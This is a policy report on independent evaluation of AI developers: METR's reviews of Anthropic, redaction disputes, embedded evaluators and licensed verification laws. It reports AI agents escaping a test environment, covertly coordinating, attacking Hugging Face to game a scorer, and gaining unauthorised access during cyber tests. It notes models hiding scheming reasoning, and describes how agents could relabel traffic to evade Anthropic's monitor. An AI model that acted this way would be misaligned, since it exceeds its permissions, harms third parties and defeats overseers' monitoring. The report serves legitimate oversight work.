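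In November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

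Outsiders can do little to check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

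In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the material is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was measuring. The second reason is serious but also convenient for Anthropic, and only people who have seen the evidence can judge how much of it that reason justifies cutting.

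Anthropic could have blocked publication of the first three reviews but removed almost nothing from them. It made heavy cuts only once METR had deep access. The deeper access probably led to the cuts, because an evaluator that sees more secrets has more that it cannot publish. Better access should make METR's conclusions more accurate, but the public has to take more of them on METR's word.

### Ties to Anthropic

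METR's personal connections therefore matter more than they would if anyone could rerun its work. They drew attention in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR is too close to the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under that standard.

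The comparison is fair, because METR's rules on donations don't cover friendships, and disclosing a friendship does not make anyone more willing to embarrass a friend. Accountants take the conflicted person off the job, which is easier in a large firm than in a body with a few dozen staff. A stricter rule might also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes a more partisan case, drawing on the New York Post. It points out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. It also points out that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties at university to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that several METR staff came from Oxford. Accountants'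 rules are meant to catch ties like a shared house, but this one involves the head of METR's parent organisation, who now works at CAISI. Where people studied and what they believed as students are weak evidence of whether a review is accurate.

The Blaze also mentions Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela and founded Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. That link is more relevant to AVERI, which lists Coefficient Giving as a donor, than to METR, which does not, though METR's published donor list is incomplete.

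METR's findings are better evidence of whether it favours Anthropic than its staff's biographies are, but the findings are mixed. METR caught the miscounted answer, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and raised the possibility that the models had crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could have kept quiet about all three. But METR has agreed every time with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Either a low risk or a friendly reviewer could explain this, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

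### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, but it depends on Anthropic operationally because it can assess the company's internal data only if the company provides it.

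Withdrawing access would have a downside for Anthropic, however. METR was free to tell the public about the March and May reviews while they were under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed one. METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and could keep operating if it fell out with any one of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report* it assessed four companies at once, which made it more awkward for any of them to pull out. METR stated in the report that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

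This kind of leverage belongs mostly to well-known evaluators, and refusing a developer's money does not by itself give an evaluator the right to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR's team inside Anthropic now works under terms that give the company no veto over its findings on risk. SecureBio, also a non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

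Gyges also makes the harsher charge that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A favourable review is useful to a company about to sell shares, and lawmakers may feel less need to act if they believe someone independent is already watching. METR reduces this risk by judging a report's conclusion separately from the quality of its evidence and reasoning, though this helps careful readers more than those who see only that METR "agrees". METR's work also does not always flatter the company. The November assessment led to headlines about Anthropic speeding up while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

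Hiring more staff would take more money, and donors may not provide it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund instead. METR's rules make its own shortage somewhat worse by barring it from taking money from people who work for frontier developers. Judging by AVERI's list of donors, these people are among those most willing to pay for outside scrutiny.

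## Evaluators embedded in the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. The first step he proposed, according to the French technology site Clubic, was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its rivals did, and offered the evaluators desks, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

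The proposal addresses a weakness of METR's earlier reviews. An evaluator who works from a company's risk report can find errors in it but may never learn what the company left out. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei argues that embedded evaluators are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices.

### What an insider can see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during developers' internal testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

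Charnock and colleagues argue that an embedded evaluator could also watch a model change during training. In one stretch of training, OpenAI's o3 went from voicing suspicion that it was being evaluated 2% of the time to over 20%. A model may also scheme more as training goes on, then learn to hide its reasoning or phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the finished model would find nothing wrong. An embedded evaluator could test versions the developer saved during training and look for the training exercises that rewarded the behaviour.

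Staff often know things that nobody has written down. An evaluator can interview them and sit in on meetings to find out whether the company makes decisions the way its policies describe. However, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator cannot see.

Amodei's plan also needs someone to check that companies keep their promises. If developers agreed to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI speed up their own research, an evaluator would need their internal records and help from their technical staff to verify that they were complying.

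The best evidence for embedding comes from a trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could relabel its traffic by changing a single setting and so avoid monitoring altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day. METR announced on October 22 that it and Redwood had also found several new vulnerabilities in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring.

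Some of the work on this list can be done remotely. A developer can let outsiders test partly trained models over the internet, much as it does with finished ones, and METR has collected information from four companies by questionnaire. Attacking a live monitoring system from outside is much harder. The developer could build a copy for the evaluator, but the real systems change so often that the copy might soon be out of date, and the evaluator could not easily tell. Working on site is also safer for the developer, which can keep its secrets on its own machines.

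Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently, because a company's models and safeguards may change soon after a short visit. One-off visits also let a company invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Their minimum programme covers the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. They want a detailed public report at least every three months.

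### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends its scheme by comparing it with banking. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer can, so regulators put examiners inside the bank to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. Each nuclear plant also has at least two resident inspectors.

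Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. The biggest difference is that examiners have a legal right of access, so a bank cannot choose them or remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to invite.

A bank regulator can also order a bank to change its practices. METR had no such power over Anthropic in March, and its public report describes no procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious findings to a named senior employee, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. They concede that developers may be reluctant to accept the last step while the arrangement is voluntary.

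Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, which works because they report to an authority that can act on them. Most embedded AI evaluators have no such authority to report to. Their main way to pressure a company is to publish, so they need stronger publication rights than bank examiners do.

People who work in the same office for years make friends there and may hope for a job, a problem that banking has had to deal with and AI evaluators will share. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and rotating staff between reviews. But a new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and few people are available to rotate. An easier option is to have colleagues who are not embedded in the company check the findings periodically.

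### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

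Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", and its text leaves room for governments to write its measures into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord does not commit anyone to embedded evaluation, so a company could hire an auditor to read its documents for a week and still claim to have complied. The board committee may be more useful, because it would receive the evaluators' reports directly and be responsible for getting the problems fixed. That would give evaluators a way to bypass a manager who ignored them, which METR's March trial lacked.

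Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. He had welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

### Accenture and its business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, several times UK AISI's budget.

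Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It justifies this by citing the work's urgency, and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a fund that many developers would pay into. Until then, the arrangement conflicts with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially.

Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Some of these staff install Claude in clients' systems. TechInformed quoted Amodei on Accenture's plan to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its own developers, which was to be Anthropic's largest deployment yet.

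Faculty was an independent British company until Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026. Its staff of about 400 would join Accenture, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The evaluator's parent company recommends Claude to clients and builds its own work around it, so a finding by Faculty that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. A pooled fund would remove the direct payments but leave this conflict in place.

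The conflict might matter less if Faculty passed its findings to a body that could check them. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

### METR and the three tiers

METR pays its own staff and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

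The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because METR also works with other companies. When the stakes justify it, Anthropic tries to share those details after internal approval. An information barrier keeps the team's work from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

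CNA reported that Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Approval to publish | Redaction | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Required | Anthropic can withhold approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Not required | Anthropic can require cuts, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
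| 3 | Close to an employee's | Not required | As in tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a cut goes too far, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's March and May reviews.

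Newer partners start with less access and freedom while Anthropic checks whether they can keep information confidential and have the skills and resources for the work. It will consider giving SecureBio more of both once the current review is finished. Some caution is reasonable with an organisation that has never handled such material. But a tier 1 evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which makes that decision. The public also cannot tell what Anthropic refused to let a tier 1 evaluator publish.

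### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI has been slower to spell out its terms. Its main step since October was to reach agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo can publish about as freely as evaluators in tier 2 of Anthropic's scheme, but OpenAI has more control over the work because it has a say in who joins an assessing team and whom the team interviews.

An assessor who can talk only to people the company has picked loses much of the benefit of being inside. The staff most likely to know about a problem may be the ones the company would rather keep away from visitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that developers grant access by default and give a reason whenever they refuse.

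### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

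Neither company denied the account outright, but Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. The tiers it announced a few days later divide evaluators in essentially the same way. One source told Reuters that talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8.

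OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. METR and Redwood could not make that disclosure in their summary of the test of OpenAI's monitoring.

An embedded evaluator may overhear company conversations unrelated to the review, or learn techniques that a rival would pay for. The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. Companies may also fear lawsuits. A US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that material shared with an AI evaluator could be open to similar demands. A company that refuses to host evaluators avoids this risk, so a voluntary system can put companies that cooperate at a disadvantage.

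Evaluators set out their own conditions in an open letter on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 researchers signed it that day, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and by mid-October it had over 200 signatures. The signatories wanted evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", which meant at a minimum that a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings.

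METR appears to meet these conditions at Anthropic, but Accenture does not, because its Claude business is significant in any ordinary sense of the word. Accenture's fee alone would not necessarily break the rules, since the letter prohibits only payments that depend on the result.

METR followed with its own proposal on October 14, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see. Privacy matters because employees are unlikely to criticise a manager who is in the room.

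Rumman Chowdhury, who was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, doubts that written terms are enough. She told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "they know that it comes at a cost". An evaluator with full publication rights may still soften its wording if it wants the company to invite it back. METR has admitted to this kind of pressure in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

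### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared place to leave messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

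OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. After sending OpenAI a first report, the team returned for two days in August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. The team warned in its second report that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited it back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

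Those transcripts changed some of the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They would have got this wrong if the investigation had ended on schedule. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but it had no obligation to do so.

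Over three visits, the team had only six days on site to get through around 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, so it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the unreleased model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly.

OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes, a later break-in by agents to its own systems, and earlier incidents during training. Excluding the training incidents made it harder to find out why the models had behaved this way. The team could explain in detail what the agents did and their reasoning at the time, but had much less evidence about how training had produced such agents. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that, to be thorough, investigators should be able to search a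 model's training data for similar behaviour and ideally retrain the model without parts of that data to see the effect.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a description of the engagement's scope and terms. It cut some figures and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

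The company also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They explained in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

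The investigators softened their approach because the next company could refuse to let them in. Few evaluators would admit this, and the admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A rule against paid evaluation would not have solved the problem, because METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The investigators would have had much less reason to worry about losing access if the law required developers to open serious incidents to outside investigation.

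### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR's other big test of deep access lasted far longer, from August 12 to October 29. METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's AI development had sped up, and how much of any increase came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, records of how much code staff were producing, and about 15 interviews. The company withheld a few items as too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

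The published calculation uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate that the pace had doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as a rough estimate.

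In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little thought into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Inside access changed the headline number only slightly. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for one of its models. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Access was more useful for explaining the number, because METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also looked for shortages of data, computing power or new ideas that might soon slow Anthropic down, and found no convincing sign of any within 12 months.

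METR was least sure of this last conclusion, having changed its view several times as it received more detail. The conclusion is also among the hardest for outsiders to check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The published index required less inside access than the rest of the work.

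The study still disclosed something Anthropic had not. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat reported. A reviewer with only the public report could not have made that comparison.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the cuts, stressed that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. The project began earlier and gave METR weaker rights. METR's embedded team has the stronger rights of tier 3, but these might not have saved much of the missing evidence, because Amodei's proposed grounds for redaction include commercial sensitivity, one of McCandlish's two reasons for the cuts. The embedded team could object in public but could not publish the redacted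 material.

Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without the company's permission and without releasing it to competitors.

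## A licensed market of verifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators get access, and few organisations could take METR's place if it fell out with one of them. Supporters of a licensed market want a public authority, not the developers, to decide who is qualified. The authority would approve many private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete for the work.

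A market of verifiers can grow with demand because a firm can hire as soon as it has more customers, whereas a government institute has to wait for its legislature to vote it more money and a non-profit has to find donors. Other kinds of inspection have grown from small beginnings. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to Tech Policy Press, it became the first TÜV, part of an inspection system that now covers everything from cars to medical devices. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* puts the worldwide testing, inspection and certification industry at over $400 billion. Fathom has a stake in the argument, since it sponsored California's law on IVOs, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

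If there were many qualified firms, developers and governments could do without any one of them. A firm with a conflict of interest could withdraw, and another could take over.

Finally, a firm that did poor work could lose its licence and with it much of its income. At present a developer can drop an evaluator, but it has at least as much reason to drop a strict one as a careless one.

### The laws so far

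Three states have passed laws on outside assessment, and members of Congress have proposed two federal versions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews these laws and proposals as of October 2026 and offers a fuller design. Virginia has commissioned a study of the idea, and Ohio has a bill for a voluntary licence.

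| Law or bill | Who approves verifiers | Is assessment compulsory? | Independence and other terms | Status and start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not for a particular result, and may not control the verifier | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | No, but only registered auditors may do audits needed to comply with state law | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
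| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection; five at most | No | Applicants submit their own policies on independence | Passed May 2026; pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires the auditor | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer | Signed July 2026; audits start January 1, 2028 |
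| FRONTIER AI Act | US Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year for very large frontier developers | CAISI would also develop evaluation standards | Introduced July 2026; not law |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Provides for audits twice a year | Verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct; overrides some state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Each of the state laws has only part of what a licensed market needs. Illinois requires audits but does not require auditors to be approved, so a careless auditor has no licence to lose. California and Connecticut approve verifiers but do not require developers to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act would combine licences with compulsory assessment.

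Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires the kind of compliance audit that Illinois does. The Illinois law applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) expects only a handful of companies to meet both thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0.

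Under a May version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor checks only whether the developer has published the required documents and followed its own framework, so a company with low standards could pass by meeting them.

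The May text is stronger on access. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid copying. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must describe what it cut and why. According to National Law Review, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency get the full report, whereas the May text let developers redact the copies sent to those offices too.

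In California and Connecticut, developers need another reason to pay for an assessment, and the main one offered is help in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of California's bill would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

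Connecticut lets developers cite a verification when private parties sue over injury or property damage, but not when the state takes action against them. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. More legal protection would attract more developers, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient verifier.

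### Approving verifiers without agreed standards

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the Illinois audit requirement because private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended the requirement by pointing to small specialist firms and the large accounting firms. His defence addresses whether anyone could do the audits, but not the lack of standards.

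People who assess AI systems for a living complain about the lack of common standards. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence organises evaluations, said she helps clients define what good performance is "a hundred percent of the time". If each firm defines this separately with each client, outsiders can't compare results across firms. AEF-1 doesn't solve this, because it doesn't set out how safe a model should be.

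So far the laws mostly postpone the problem. California's agency has until 2028 to set its criteria, drawing on whatever standards governments, industry and professional bodies have produced by then. Connecticut asks each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it. The state has to approve the applicants, but it could still end up with five verifiers that each certify models against a different definition.

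Connecticut can withdraw its approval of a verifier if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verification was supposed to prevent, and the failure exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This rule is sensible for everyday products, because small failures would expose a bad verifier fairly early. It is much less useful against catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence of a bad verifier might be the catastrophe itself.

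California's register of auditors will do even less to screen them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must name the standards they use and explain any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they don't have to pass a test to register. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically meet the register's independence rules. This may bring the big accounting firms in quickly, though auditing a company takes different skills from making a model misbehave. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

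Kalkar and colleagues would have a licensing body start by checking what it already can, which is a firm's technical skills, knowledge of the field in question and quality control. As researchers validated better methods, the body would require licensed firms to use them. Until then, verifiers would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question. This seems the most workable answer, but an early licence would show only that competent people had done the work, possibly with a test that measured the wrong thing.

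Illinois will require audits whether or not the methods have matured. Auditors had about a year and a half to prepare when the governor signed the law in July 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. By early December they had less than 13 months left.

### Who picks the verifier

Having many verifiers is an advantage only if the company being assessed can't choose among them. Otherwise, each new firm gives the company another chance to find a lenient one. California and Illinois both forbid payments that depend on the result, but a verifier can still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. An early draft of California's register law barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

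Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for assessments but not choose who carries them out. They also argue that IVOs should assess the AI products that ordinary businesses use, not just frontier models. This would cover harms that current laws do not, but it would also create a much larger market for companies like Humane Intelligence, where two of the four authors, including Chowdhury, work.

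### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model and claims that its safeguards prevent people from using it to break into computer networks.

Before anyone tests the model, lawmakers must decide that this kind of risk needs an outside assessment. Kalkar and colleagues suggest criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, and whether existing regulators can already assess it. Verifiers only apply the criteria, so they can't create work for themselves by declaring new risks.

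A designation body has already approved several firms for cybersecurity work. It approves firms for particular kinds of assessment, so a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms can't bid for this job. The body can be part of a government or independent of one, but it never carries out assessments itself.

The developer has already paid into a pooled fund, as the law requires. Its fee depends on how much work its models are likely to create, how complex that work is and how much access it needs. A fund administrator collects the money and invites bids. It is housed in the designation body but governed separately, and neither developers nor verifiers have a say in how it is run.

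Each bidder submits a plan that names the model version, the question, the methods, and the evidence and access it needs. A committee rejects any plan that falls short on technical quality, security or staffing, then compares the prices of the rest. If several firms remain, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The developer can object that the winner has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

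Once work begins, the verifier may ask for records of past attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If the developer refuses because the records contain customers' conversations, it has to propose an alternative, such as a sample with the names removed. If the verifier thinks the sample is too small to support a conclusion, an arbitration authority makes a final and legally binding decision. This is the biggest change from current practice, in which an evaluator can do little about a refusal except complain in public.

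If the developer still doesn't produce the records, or they don't exist, the verifier reports what it could not assess, and it can conclude that there is too little evidence to support the developer's claim. A company therefore can't pass by withholding information. Delay could still be a problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so even a few weeks of arbitration could leave the verifier assessing a model that is about to be replaced.

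The fund pays the verifier in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect, and submits its final assessment. The verifier is paid only if it used certified evaluators and either followed its plan or documented and justified any changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator doesn't see the findings, because knowing them might influence whom it hires next.

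Payment by plan suits a test whose design is clear in advance better than an open-ended investigation, such as the one into the Hugging Face attack. The designation body would have to review any change to scope or budget. That would be slower than OpenAI's informal invitations to return, but the developer could not simply decline to extend the work.

If the verifier finds a way round the safeguards, it describes the problem and the evidence that would demonstrate a fix. The developer makes changes, and the verifier tests the model again, including for new faults the changes may have caused. If the developer disputes the finding, licensed verifiers who took no part in the original work review it. The fund pays for the review from a reserve that neither the developer nor the original verifier can block.

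The verifier then reports in several versions.

| Who receives it | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The developer and the designation body | Everything, including confidential evidence |
| A regulator or court, if the developer has to correct something | Everything, under the same security rules |
| The arbitration authority or a review panel | The parts that concern the dispute |
| A business that uses the model in its own product | How the model performs in that product, without the developer's secrets |
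| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many assessments |
| The public | What the assessment covered, the overall result and its limits |

The public might get less detail from this statement than it now gets from METR's reviews, but an authority that could punish a bad verifier would see all the evidence, including the parts that developers currently cut from published reports.

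Kalkar and colleagues want the verifier's findings to serve as evidence, leaving regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. The verifier would not decide whether the developer could release the model. Most of the institutions in this example don't exist yet, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators.

### The AI Assessment Fund

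Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a simpler fund that developers could start without a new law. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and contributions would rise automatically with that spending. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

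At those rates, five companies would pay a total of $50 million to $250 million. Even $50 million could fund the most demanding audits described by Brundage and colleagues for a handful of developers, if enough evaluators could be found.

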